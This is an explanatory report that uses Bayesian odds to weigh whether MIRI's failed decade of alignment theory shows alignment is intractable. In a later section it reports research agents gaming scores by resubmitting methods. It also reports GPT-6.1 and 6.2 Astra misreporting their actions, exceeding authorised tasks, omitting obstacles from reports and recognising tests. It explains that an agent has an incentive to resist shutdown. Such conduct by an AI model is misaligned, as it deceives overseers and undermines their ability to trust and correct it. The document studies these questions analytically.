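# How strongly a decade of failed theory work should update beliefs about intractability

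## The question, the record and Bayes' rule

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. From 2013 until about 2022 it mainly did technical research, much of it mathematical, on how to build such systems safely, but this research did not produce a solution. In 2020 one of MIRI's leaders reported that its newest programme had "largely failed", and in 2024 the organisation wrote that the whole field was very unlikely to solve the problem in time. A decade of work by capable people without a solution could mean that the problem is intractable, or little more than that one small organisation did not find the answer. In this report, "intractable" always means not solvable by a stated kind of solver within a stated time.

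Both readings have defenders. *A Simple Explanation of AGI Risk* (TurnTrout, 2025) describes the dangers of advanced AI for a lay audience. TurnTrout, a Google DeepMind researcher speaking only for himself, wrote that he did not think it hard, as a question of computer science, to get an AI to prioritise the goals its makers intended. A shocked reader objected that MIRI had worked on that problem for two decades and failed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took nearly the opposite view to that reader's in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, whose confidence that the problem is hard seemed to Christiano to rest largely on Yudkowsky's own experience of working on it. Christiano replied that society had spent very little total effort on the problem. MIRI had looked for a formula for corrigibility (roughly, an AI's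 willingness to let people correct it) and had not found one, and he called this "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable.

The disagreement affects where people and money go. Someone who finds the record thin rather than damning has reason to fund more theorists instead of a halt to AI development. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, believe that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting the technical problem. In a reply to a post called *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky evidently shortened this to "back off and augment". The reviewer, who also works on theory, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because they have confidence in their own research agenda. A reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement argued that so few people had tried original lines of attack that the record was not "overwhelming evidence"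 of doom, and that more people should be trying.

### Alignment and agent foundations

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The difficult case is a system much more capable than the people who made it. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) described its research question as how to build AI systems far smarter than humans without causing an extinction-scale catastrophe.

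Researchers use different standards for success, but none of the people in this dispute asks for perfection. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, counts the problem as solved if a powerful system does its work and leaves any survivors (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, Christiano described a narrower failure, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want, but the AI they get isn't trying to do it.

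Agent foundations is mathematical research on reasoning, decisions and goals in idealised agents, meant to support AI alignment. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Much of the work starts from a mismatch between the usual mathematical models and real machines. In the usual model, the agent and its environment are separate, and a fixed channel carries observations to the agent and actions to the environment. A real AI is part of the physical world it reasons about, and it can change itself as well as its surroundings.

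Two pieces of work that MIRI (2020) named as its most interesting public research that year illustrate this kind of theory. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between agent and environment as depending on how one divides up a situation, whereas the older model assumes the boundary. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth, as is normal for any reasoner smaller than the world it studies. MIRI justified such work by arguing that progress often stalls because researchers use the wrong concepts or have no simple formalism in which to test their intuitions. Neither piece is software that a company could install, and the aim was to gain understanding from which a method for building safe systems would follow later.

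### The record, 2000 to 2026

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities and fields of inquiry around existential risk and good reasoning.

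The decade starts in 2013, when MIRI took its present name and made agent foundations its focus. It ran workshops for researchers from other backgrounds and paid for groups elsewhere to hold their own. By 2017 its leaders had grown more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they opened a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions, which was the primary focus until 2020. The mathematical work continued alongside it. MIRI dates that work from 2013 to 2018 on its *About MIRI* page, but it still had a small agent foundations team in 2022.

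In December 2019 MIRI claimed "steady progress" on the new directions but admitted it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares, then executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was referring to the 2017 programme, and he named three possible causes without choosing among them. He wrote that part of the trouble was that the work was moving too slowly for a field with a deadline.

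For two years MIRI looked for better plans, supported both research programmes on a smaller scale and wrote up its views. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He thought it very unlikely that the alignment field could progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. First, MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Second, the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings than MIRI had expected. The move is therefore weak evidence of how hard the problem is. An organisation can leave a tractable problem because time is short or because it has found a better use for its staff, and MIRI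 reported both. One of Bourgon's colleagues, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage over the medium and long term.

MIRI has kept to its new course. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, built with anything like present techniques. Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview with Soares, presents the book as the point when he gave up the technical route after a decade on it. By December 2025 MIRI consisted mainly of a communications team and a governance team, with a small amount of in-house alignment research remaining (MIRI 2025). Money is no longer the constraint. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026),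 gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, on top of the largest fundraiser in its history, roughly tripled its reserves.

MIRI's stated position in 2026 is that alignment is not on track to be solved before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until it has been solved. *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported an interview, published in October, in which Soares put the probability that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50% but said he did not think it inevitable. Demanding a stop until the problem is solved makes sense only if more time could bring a solution, so MIRI's stated pessimism is about the time available.

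### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far a piece of evidence should move a belief is a question with an exact answer, once one has put numbers on a few judgements. Let I be the claim that alignment is intractable for human researchers within fifty years, and T the claim that human researchers can solve it in that time. Fifty years is an illustrative choice. Let F be the observed failure: MIRI worked on the problem for a decade and did not solve it. Write P(I) for the probability of I before taking F into account (the prior) and P(I | F), read "the probability of I given F", for the probability afterwards (the posterior). Bayes' rule in its ordinary form is

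P(I | F) = P(I) × P(F | I) / P(F)

The same equation holds with T in place of I. Dividing the first by the second removes P(F), the overall probability of the failure, which appears in both:

P(I | F) / P(T | F) = [P(I) / P(T)] × [P(F | I) / P(F | T)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the probability that the problem is intractable divided by the probability that it is tractable, given the observed failure. The first bracket is the prior odds. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed failure if the problem is intractable divided by its probability if the problem is tractable. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours intractability, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probability of intractability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

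Suppose someone gave I a probability of 20% in 2013, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the likelihood ratio is 2, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the probability is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. If the ratio is 10, the posterior odds are 2.5, and the probability is 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%. The likelihood ratio therefore determines whether the same failure leaves this person thinking intractability is less or more likely than not. The prior and likelihood ratios here are invented, as are all other inputs in this section without a cited source.

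If no human researchers can solve the problem in fifty years, then MIRI could not have solved it in ten, so P(F | I) is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / P(F | T), and the dispute is entirely about how probable the failure was if the problem is tractable. The fact that an intractable problem would have produced this record does not by itself show that the problem is probably intractable, because a tractable problem might have produced the same record.

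The table turns the denominator around and starts from the chance that MIRI would have succeeded within the decade, supposing that T is true.

| Chance of success in the decade if tractable | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior | Posterior from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 11% | 22% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 13% | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 53% | 71% |
| 98.8% | 81 | 90% | 95% |

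Christiano's position fits near the top. He doubted that MIRI could solve, or even make much progress on, the "large majority" of the problems that established fields of research routinely solve. If "large majority" is taken to mean nine in ten, and alignment is no easier for MIRI than a typical problem of that kind, then P(F | T) is at least 0.9 and the ratio is at most 1.11, which would raise a 20% prior to at most 22%. TurnTrout's answer to the shocked reader leads to the same row for a different reason. He thought that MIRI had failed partly because it had made incorrect assumptions about the problem, and a group working from incorrect assumptions would probably fail whether or not the problem was tractable.

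Another of Christiano's beliefs favours a larger update. In the 2019 conversation, AI Impacts recorded his view that many technical problems feel intractably hard and then yield to ten years of effort, and that it is rare for a clean algorithmic problem to still seem very hard after society has worked on it for ten years. This is a reason for hope until the ten years are up, but after that, failure is evidence of intractability, because the more reliably tractable problems are solved within a decade, the less probable a decade of failure is under T. Christiano can hold both views only because he thinks the decade in question contained little effort. If MIRI's work had amounted to what a whole research field does in ten years, his view of how problems behave would imply a likelihood ratio well above 1.11.

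### What a large update demands

Suppose MIRI's failure alone raised someone's belief that the problem is intractable from 10% to 90%. The odds went from 1:9 to 9:1, so the likelihood ratio must be 9 divided by 1/9, or 81. Since P(F | I) cannot exceed 1, P(F | T) can be at most 1/81, or about 1.2%. The update therefore requires that a tractable problem would have had at least about a 99% chance of being solved within the decade.

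Anyone who makes this update must also have given MIRI an 89% chance of success in 2013, before the work began. The implied probability of failure was 0.1 × 1 for the worlds where the problem is intractable plus 0.9 × 1/81 for the worlds where it is tractable, or 0.11 in all. Hardly anyone seems likely to have been that optimistic. In Soares's own account of the 2017 programme, there were "various reasons to hope this could work, despite the obvious difficulties", which reads like a description of a long shot. The failure of a long shot is only weak evidence that the problem is intractable.

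A high final probability does not require a large update, however, so the pessimism of MIRI's leaders does not show that they updated strongly on the failed decade. Yudkowsky opens *AGI Ruin* with features of the problem itself: a solution has to work on the first critical try, and it has to arrive before less careful groups build the same systems. Arguments like these could have justified a high probability of failure before anyone at MIRI had proved a theorem. If two people agree that the failed decade has a likelihood ratio of 2, the one who started at 90% ends at 95%, and the one who started at 10% ends at 18%.

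## Deciding what failed and what "intractable" means

The calculations so far use as evidence the fact that MIRI worked on the problem for a decade and did not solve it. People who argue about this record often mean different things by "the problem". If one person means building a superintelligence safely and another means a particular piece of mathematics, they can agree on every fact about MIRI and still arrive at different likelihood ratios.

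At least five problems go by the same name, and explaining one of them requires a term from machine learning. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern AI, adjusts the billions of numbers inside a network a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. Nobody designs the mechanisms that result, and people find them hard to understand.

| Problem | What would count as success | Result of the decade | What the failure bears on |
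|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning a superintelligence | A method that people have good reason to trust with survival at stake | Unsolved, by MIRI and by everyone else | Alignment as a whole |
| MIRI's 2017 search for foundations that avoid gradient descent | A general way to build AI whose workings people can read and direct | Largely failed, in its leaders' judgement | That route to alignment |
| A coherent formula for corrigibility | A goal under which an agent accepts correction however capable it becomes | Not found | Exact definitions of corrigibility |
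| Theoretical tools, such as a theory of logical uncertainty | A sound account of one part of reasoning | Partial success | The tool, and alignment only if alignment needs it |
| Making present models behave as intended | Models that keep to their instructions and report honestly, in use as well as in tests | Outside MIRI's programme; mixed results elsewhere | Almost nothing, since MIRI did not attempt it |

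### Aligning a superintelligence

By the most demanding standard, everyone has failed. MIRI conceded in its 2024 update that the field had made little progress relative to what the task requires, "including at MIRI", and complained that most other researchers were not working on the core difficulties.

However, MIRI's mathematics never aimed directly at a finished method. Nate Soares, with help from several colleagues, wrote in *2018 update* (2018) that the aim was to clear up enough confusion about alignment for later developers to see the problem plainly. He cited Yudkowsky's comparison to people trying to land on the Moon before they understand Newtonian mechanics or calculus. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning that one can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but doesn't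 confuse an ordinary student today, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on.

Outsiders have trouble judging work aimed at deconfusion. Soares admitted that, for the moment, people had to recognise it mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. A decade of work could end without an aligned superintelligence whether it had failed completely at deconfusion or had a fair amount of success.

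In 2018, Soares thought it "very possible" that, with enough engineers, MIRI would clear up enough of the confusion before AGI arrived. This sounds more hopeful than his 2020 remark about "various reasons to hope". Anyone who shared his earlier confidence had to revise their beliefs more when the work stalled. If "very possible" meant a 50% chance of success given a tractable problem, the earlier table gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

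### What the 2020 verdict covered

The clearest failure is the programme MIRI began in 2017, which grew out of work that MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein had started around 2015. According to Soares's 2018 account, its researchers wanted entirely new low-level foundations for optimisation (the search for whatever scores best by some measure), designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the result. These foundations could be slower or more costly than gradient descent, but they had to apply as broadly. The researchers also looked for parts of cognition that could be made transparent, and built software to test their intuitions. Soares wrote that none of them expected the research to fail soon, and that some hoped it would make it possible to work on the whole list of basic alignment problems. In 2020 he announced that it had largely failed.

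Even so, MIRI's 2020 update reported that many staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory, and that some would try to rescue the project. MIRI had kept the technical details private, so outsiders could not check how close the work had come to succeeding.

What this failure implies about alignment depends on whether an AGI built on principles like those of today's systems would be too opaque to align, as MIRI believed and many others deny. For someone who agrees with MIRI, losing an alternative to gradient descent is bad news for alignment in general. Someone who thinks researchers can align systems trained by gradient descent learns only that one proposed replacement failed.

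Soares's words did not apply to all of agent foundations. When a reader described MIRI as giving up its current approach to agent foundations, Rob Bensinger, who worked there, replied that MIRI was scaling back the 2017 directions but still pursuing agent foundations. The reader explained that they had used the term for any research towards a basic understanding of agency, which would include the 2017 programme. Bensinger meant only the problems in MIRI's original agenda and its later work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Most of the confusion about the verdict comes from these two uses of "agent foundations".

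The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to expand it. After the 2025 book, a MIRI employee defending the organisation's record to potential donors called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become basic to discussions of agency elsewhere. The employee was giving a personal opinion and judged the team by its influence on other researchers, a standard that a team could fully meet without solving alignment.

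Soares had, however, described the 2017 work as "quite contiguous" with the older research, and warned engineers that if the older results did not excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. So the failure of one programme is some evidence against the other. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the 2017 programme failed because of ideas the two shared or because of something particular to it, and Soares did not know which.

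### Narrow failures and wide conclusions

Corrigibility and logical uncertainty are much smaller problems than alignment, and one can say more exactly what would solve them.

A corrigible AI lets people change it, retrain it or switch it off, and does not resist or deceive them to prevent it. An agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it once people switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them. A coherent formula for corrigibility would describe an agent without that reason, and would have to remain valid as the agent became more capable. In 2018 Soares listed an early statement of the corrigibility problem among MIRI's contributions, so on his account the decade's work succeeded in posing the problem but failed to solve it. Neither result settles whether a company could train a system that accepts correction in practice. People teach dogs to come when called without a formula for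 obedience, although failing to train a dog is much less dangerous than failing to train a superintelligence.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows. The trillionth digit of pi is fixed by the definition of pi, but a person who has not computed it may reasonably give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from one's assumptions. Success would be a theory of how a reasoner with limited time should form and revise such probabilities. MIRI made partial progress during the decade with logical induction, which Soares called an interesting hint and "not a full answer". Even a full answer would have left most of the alignment problem unsolved.

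How far should a failure on one of these smaller problems move a belief about alignment? Take the corrigibility formula, and keep I and T from before: human researchers cannot, or can, solve alignment within fifty years. Let i be the probability that the formula is beyond the same researchers in the same period if I is true, and let t be that probability if T is true. Let s be the chance that the decade would have produced the formula, supposing that it was within their reach. The decade ends without a formula either because the formula was out of reach or because the researchers missed it, so

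P(no formula | I) = i + (1 − i)(1 − s) = 1 − s(1 − i)

P(no formula | T) = t + (1 − t)(1 − s) = 1 − s(1 − t)

If i = 0.9, t = 0.5 and s = 0.5, values invented for illustration, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.75, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.75, or 1.27. Someone who began with a 20% belief that alignment is intractable would move to 24%. Their belief that the formula is out of reach would rise much more, from 58% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) to 73%. The odds double because failure is certain if the formula is out of reach but only 50% likely if it is reachable.

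More effort cannot close this gap entirely. Even if a decade of work had been certain to find any formula within reach (s = 1), the ratio for alignment would be i / t, or 1.8, and the belief would rise only to 31%. If a formula is as likely to be out of reach when alignment is tractable as when it is intractable, then i equals t, the ratio is 1, and failure to find the formula is no evidence about alignment, however hard people looked. Much of the argument over MIRI's narrower failures is therefore about i and t, which depend on whether a real solution to alignment would need this kind of mathematics and not on how long people searched.

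### Making present models behave

Many people now use "alignment" for the more immediate problem of getting the models that companies already sell to behave as their makers intend. MIRI did not try to solve this problem, so it did not fail at it. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI's work was not an attempt to improve the robustness of current systems. Others have worked on the problem a great deal, with mixed results as of 2026.

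Some of the work has gone well enough for AI agents to take over part of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents worked for up to two days. For all ten kinds, the leading method then beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

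The comparison with people was less fair. Twenty-eight researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Between them they covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. In a separate trial that was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The data raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

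Chen and colleagues, two of whom have Anthropic affiliations, limit their claim to failures that existing tests can measure. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also found that the agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by submitting the same method repeatedly to get a lucky score. MIRI worries about failures that nobody knows how to test for, or that appear only when a system is too dangerous to risk a failed test. This experiment could not have addressed that worry.

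OpenAI's results over the same months were more mixed. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the scope of what users had authorised. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, internal tests of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. OpenAI cancelled the release planned for October.

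Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November to replace 6.1, which it had held back less than two months earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not fully reassured, though the sequence of defect, delay and new version looks like an ordinary engineering problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, he quoted OpenAI's findings that 6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that can recognise a test may behave better there than elsewhere, which makes its scores harder to trust.

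These cases show why TurnTrout and his shocked reader could misunderstand each other. Someone who uses "alignment" to mean this problem can look at test results that change from month to month, and has little reason to consult a mathematical programme from 2013. Neither case is strong evidence on whether MIRI's decade of theory work should count against alignment.

### Three claims called "intractable"

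The failure is supposed to show that alignment is "intractable", which can mean that it is impossible in principle, for any solver given any amount of time. It can also mean that alignment is beyond unaided humans, which in the earlier calculation means human researchers of present ability working for fifty years. Or it can mean that human researchers will not solve it before a deadline, usually the arrival of AGI.

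These claims differ greatly in strength. Anything impossible in principle is also beyond unaided humans, and anything humans cannot do in fifty years, they also cannot do by an earlier deadline. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that in 2013 someone gave the three claims probabilities of 1%, 20% and 60%, with a deadline in the 2030s. In the remaining 40% of cases, researchers could solve the problem in time, and MIRI had a 25% chance of solving it within its decade. The overall probability that MIRI would fail was then 1 − 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.9. If any of the three claims is true, MIRI was certain to fail, so Bayes' rule divides each claim's probability by 0.9.

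| Claim | Before | Likelihood ratio | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | 1% | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| Beyond unaided humans within fifty years | 20% | 1.14 | 22% |
| Not solvable before the deadline | 60% | 1.33 | 67% |

The same failure raises the probability of the claim about the deadline by seven percentage points and that of the claim of impossibility by a tenth of a point. Someone who says "alignment looks intractable" after MIRI's decade of theory work may or may not be overreacting, depending on which claim they mean.

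MIRI's leaders have not claimed that alignment is impossible in principle. Soares said in 2018 that one of MIRI's contributions was showing that an aligned AI is at least theoretically possible, partly through the argument that an agent with a given goal has reason to keep it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not calling any of the difficulties impossible for "merely human science and engineering", given a century and unlimited retries. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice.

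A footnote to MIRI's 2024 update comes closest to claiming that alignment is beyond unaided humans. It gives Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people should first become smarter, for instance by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and leave the problem to their enhanced successors. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's seemingly more hopeful position two years earlier if the main obstacle is the lack of retries. People of present ability might solve alignment after many mistakes, but a superintelligence may not allow a second attempt. Levels of hope varied within MIRI, according to the footnote, and one commenter on the update thought that unenhanced humans might still solve the problem, perhaps within ten years.

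MIRI's decade of failed theory work provides little evidence about the danger of having only one try. Its theorists could throw away a false proof and start again as often as they liked, so their failure is evidence about how hard it is to find the theory when mistakes do little harm.

Most of MIRI's pessimism is about meeting a deadline. In 2020, Soares complained that the research was slow relative to AI development. He argued that when work goes slowly enough under a deadline, researchers do better to drop it and look for a project with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. The 2024 judgement that the field was very unlikely to progress "quickly enough" is also about speed relative to a deadline.

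When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years away, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years. Suppose that human researchers were certain to solve alignment in 2045. They would be too late if AGI arrived in 2032 but in time if it arrived in 2050, so a treaty that delayed AGI could make the problem solvable in time without any progress in theory. A surprisingly capable chatbot could reverse that change by bringing the expected date of AGI forward. A growing belief that alignment will not be solved in time is therefore poor evidence that anyone has learned how hard alignment is.

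### Choosing the failure after the fact

A research programme has many parts, and after ten years some will have failed. A critic who wants to show that alignment is intractable can easily make the mistake, even in good faith, of picking one failed part and describing "the problem" to match it.

Suppose a programme contains ten subproblems and that, if alignment is tractable, each independently has a 50% chance of being solved within the decade. The probability that at least one fails is then 1 − (1/2)^10, or 99.9%. Because at least one failure is nearly certain even if alignment is tractable, finding one favours intractability by a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.001. A critic who had named the failed subproblem in 2013, before anyone knew how it would turn out, would have better evidence. If each subproblem has only a 25% chance of being solved when alignment is intractable, the failure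 of the named one gives a ratio of 0.75 / 0.5, or 1.5.

Counting all ten, successes included, is better still and can reverse the conclusion. With the same invented chances, each failure multiplies the odds of intractability by 1.5 and each success halves them (0.25 / 0.5). Seven failures and three successes multiply the odds by 1.5^7 × 0.5^3, or about 2.1. Five of each multiply them by 1.5^5 × 0.5^5, or about 0.24, which favours tractability by about four to one. A critic could still accurately list five failures in that case.

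The usual protection against selective evidence is a list drawn up in advance, and MIRI left a partial one. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in forecasting each area's progress for that year, and divided the organisation's alignment research into five categories. Logical uncertainty is a central example of one category, the modelling of large physical environments that have no sharp boundary with the agent. Scoring all five categories would give a fairer sample than starting from the missing formula for corrigibility. The same caution applies to MIRI's defenders, since Soares's list of contributions from 2018 is also a selection, made by people who knew which results had worked.

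The 2017 programme is less open to this objection. MIRI made the programme its main research focus before knowing the result, so nobody had to search the record for failures to find it.

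## Listing the explanations for failure

When MIRI's 2017 programme failed, Soares did not know why. In MIRI's 2020 update he named three possible causes: "implementation failures on our part", "the inherent difficulty of the domain" and "flaws in the underlying theory". The earlier calculations compared only two claims, that alignment is intractable and that it is tractable. But a research group can fail at a tractable problem for several reasons, and how much the failure should change anyone's beliefs depends on how probable each reason was beforehand.

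### Three causes and one that is missing

Soares was explaining a single programme, but his causes can be extended to MIRI's whole decade of work on alignment.

"Inherent difficulty" corresponds to the hardness hypothesis, that the attempt failed because the problem is intractable. "Intractable" again means that human researchers cannot solve alignment within fifty years, so the hardness hypothesis is claim I in the earlier calculations. The match is loose because Soares meant the difficulty of building AI on foundations other than gradient descent.

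"Flaws in the underlying theory" corresponds to the misdirection hypothesis: the problem is tractable, but MIRI's approach rested on wrong assumptions, so no amount of work on it could have solved the problem. Soares acknowledged this danger in advance, conceding in his 2018 update that many ways of looking for new foundations were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", though he believed that MIRI's had a chance. TurnTrout's explanation, that MIRI had made incorrect assumptions about the problem, also fits this hypothesis.

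"Implementation failures" fit the ready hypothesis. On this view, the problem was solvable with existing tools and MIRI's approach was sound, but MIRI had bad luck, did too little work, or did the work badly. A former MIRI researcher has since complained of poor organisation and too little engagement with earlier research, while crediting MIRI with important progress.

In 2018 Soares had argued that many kinds of research become far easier at particular places and times, and that MIRI was then such a place for becoming less confused about alignment. He pointed to its past conceptual results, the research tradition built around them and his colleagues' taste for foundational questions. Separate strands of the work also seemed to be connecting. While working mainly on the new directions, he had come across a solution to the original version of an older problem about how an agent can trust the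 successors it builds.

Soares's list leaves out the immaturity hypothesis, that the problem is tractable but depends on concepts or tools that did not yet exist. He may have counted this under "inherent difficulty", but the two have very different implications for the future. As Soares noted, Archimedes did useful work in both integral and differential calculus thousands of years before calculus became something one person could simply teach another. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams on electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell then read them and found the mathematical language to express the same intuitions in three lines. Anyone who had judged either subject by its formal theory before the right concepts existed would have been far too pessimistic.

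Yudkowsky describes MIRI's own field in much the same way, comparing it to a Moon landing attempted without calculus. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published, people cannot explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun. A researcher called Beth is working on how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly spherical, airless Earth forever. She also repeatedly needs to work out a rocket's changing position from its changing acceleration. One of her group's methods is to add up many tiny vectors, which amounts to trying to invent integration. The problem was tractable, even though nobody in her world could have aimed a rocket at the Moon that year.

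A common objection to MIRI's work compares it to tenth-century Chinese philosophers studying the safety of Moon rockets based on fire arrows. MIRI's defenders reply that it was more like developing calculus early. Both sides agree that essential concepts were missing but disagree about whether anyone could have supplied them so soon.

| Hypothesis | Soares's cause | Chance that the decade ends in failure | Sensible response |
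|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness | Inherent difficulty of the domain | Certain | Halt AI development, or make people smarter first |
| Immaturity | None, unless "difficulty" includes it | Nearly certain | Develop the missing concepts, or wait for other fields to do so |
| Misdirection | Flaws in the underlying theory | Nearly certain | Support people who reject MIRI's assumptions |
| Ready | Implementation failures | Depends on the effort; low if it was adequate | Try again with more people or better management |

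MIRI's reaction in 2020 suggests that its leaders took more than one of these explanations seriously. The attempts to rescue the programme make sense if the theory was sound but the execution was poor. Because it had become less certain of the best approach, MIRI was also considering housing a more diverse set of projects, which is a natural response to misdirection.

### Keeping the explanations apart

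Bayes' rule can divide belief among these four hypotheses only if exactly one of them is true, but as described so far they overlap. A group can lack essential concepts, start from a false assumption and manage its staff badly, all at once. A deeper objection is that if a problem misleads every able researcher who tries it, its tendency to mislead looks like a property of the problem. Calling the failure "misdirection" then seems to blame the researchers for the problem's difficulty.

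Asking three questions in a fixed order removes the overlap:

1. Could human researchers solve alignment within fifty years of 2013, using whatever approaches they came to choose? If not, the hardness hypothesis is true.
2. If they could, was a solution possible within MIRI's decade for a well-staffed group, using concepts that existed or that the group could have developed in that time? If not, the immaturity hypothesis is true.
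3. If it was possible, could MIRI's own approach have led to a solution, given enough work? If not, the misdirection hypothesis is true. If so, the ready hypothesis is true.

Every possible case falls under exactly one answer. A group with a false assumption and no access to the necessary concepts is classed under immaturity, because it would have failed even with a better assumption. If Beth could have invented calculus and finished the work within her decade, her case counts as readiness, even though she started without calculus.

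The objection about misleading problems is right about some of them and wrong about others, depending on how long researchers stay misled. If alignment is so misleading that every approach people would try before 2063 fails, then human researchers cannot solve it in the period, and it is hard. If everyone was misled in 2013 but somebody would notice the mistake in 2035, it is tractable, and MIRI's failure was a case of misdirection or immaturity. Without a stated period, the two cases would be difficult to tell apart.

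The choice of period also affects which hypothesis explains the failure. If the missing concepts will arrive in 2050, the explanation is immaturity for someone who allows fifty years from 2013. It is hardness for someone who expects AGI in 2032 and, as MIRI's leaders usually do, counts only solutions that come before AGI.

### The ceiling on belief in hardness

Let F again be the observed failure, and write p(hard), p(immature), p(misdirected) and p(ready) for the probabilities of the four hypotheses before taking F into account. They add up to 1. Bayes' rule in odds form works for any pair of hypotheses, so for hardness and immaturity it gives

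P(hard | F) / P(immature | F) = [p(hard) / p(immature)] × [P(F | hard) / P(F | immature)]

If failure was certain under both, the last bracket is 1 / 1 and the odds do not change. The same holds for hardness and misdirection. Someone who thought immaturity three times as probable as hardness in 2013 should still think so after the failure. Both have become more probable, but immaturity gained three percentage points for every one that hardness gained.

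Those points can come only from the ready hypothesis, since it alone gave the decade a real chance of success. Let f be the probability of failure if the ready hypothesis is true. The overall probability of failure is the sum over the four hypotheses:

P(F) = p(hard) + p(immature) + p(misdirected) + f × p(ready)

Belief in hardness after the failure is therefore

P(hard | F) = p(hard) / [p(hard) + p(immature) + p(misdirected) + f × p(ready)]

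This is largest when f is zero, meaning that MIRI would have been certain to succeed if the ready hypothesis were true. In that case the failure eliminates the ready hypothesis completely, and

P(hard | F) = p(hard) / [p(hard) + p(immature) + p(misdirected)]

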